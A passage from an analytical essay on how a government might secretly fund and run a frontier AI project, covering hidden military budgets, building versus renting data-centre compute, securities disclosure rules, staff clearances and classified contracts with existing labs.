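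Past secret spending suggests two rough limits on how much could be hidden today. The $800 million that officials hid in the 1944 Army bill was about 1% of that year's military spending, and 1% of today's is about $10 billion. In 1985 outsiders estimated that the Pentagon hid roughly 3% to 10% of its budget, which would now be about $30 billion to $100 billion. A $10 billion project could probably fit among the other secret programs without attracting much attention. A $40 billion project would equal two-fifths of the high estimate for all hidden spending and exceed the low one. Budget analysts would notice the growth even if they couldn't say what had caused it, as they did with the B-2 in the 1980s.

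Officials could spread the cost of a state project over several years and accounts, and wartime might let them hide more. The project could also save money by using methods the labs have already developed. But leading labs' costs have been rising quickly, so a budget that made the project competitive in 2026 might not keep it competitive in 2028.

### Building or renting

How the project obtained its computing power would matter as much as the total. If the government built its own data center, one that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would cost very roughly $40 billion with its chips. Epoch AI tracks such buildings through satellite photographs and permits, and foreign governments have better satellites. Officials could put the data center on a military base and give it a dull name, but rivals would still see the power lines and cooling equipment. As with Hanford,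 officials could keep its purpose secret for some time, but hardly its existence.

Renting computing power would be much easier to hide than building data centers. Cloud companies already run separate data centers for secret government work, and Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers. A secret project that rented $10 billion of computing a year would need no new buildings of its own and would look like one more large customer.

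The seller's accounts would probably not expose it either. US accounting rules make a company disclose any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, counting the whole federal government as one customer. Amazon's yearly sales exceed $700 billion, so the government could spend nearly $70 billion a year there without triggering disclosure. Rule 0-6 would keep any classified terms out of the filings. SpaceX's prospectus revealed Anthropic's computing contract because the deal was large relative to SpaceX's business, and few contracts are that large relative to Amazon's. Some of the cloud company's engineers would notice a customer using so many chips, but they wouldn't need to know what it was computing.

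Recruiting staff discreetly would be harder. Rich said that getting security clearances for the F-117's workers "held us back". Lockheed put people who were waiting for clearance in a workshop called "the icebox", where they made parts that revealed nothing secret. A secret AI project would have more difficulty, because many leading researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get clearances. A lab's competitors would also notice if dozens of its best people left without explanation.

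The government could avoid much of this by paying an existing lab to do secret research with the staff and computers it already has. The lab's shareholders would see at most some extra revenue. If the research showed how to triple the lab's speed, officials could classify the result, which would prevent the lab from describing it in a quarterly report.

That would put a lab like Anthropic in an awkward position, since it has told investors that it expects its progress to double. SEC rules would keep the classified reason out of its filings but would not let it leave a misleading figure there. The lab's lawyers might ask the agency to clear a vaguer sentence, which Rule 171 allows because an agency can decide that disclosing some information about a secret subject would do no harm.
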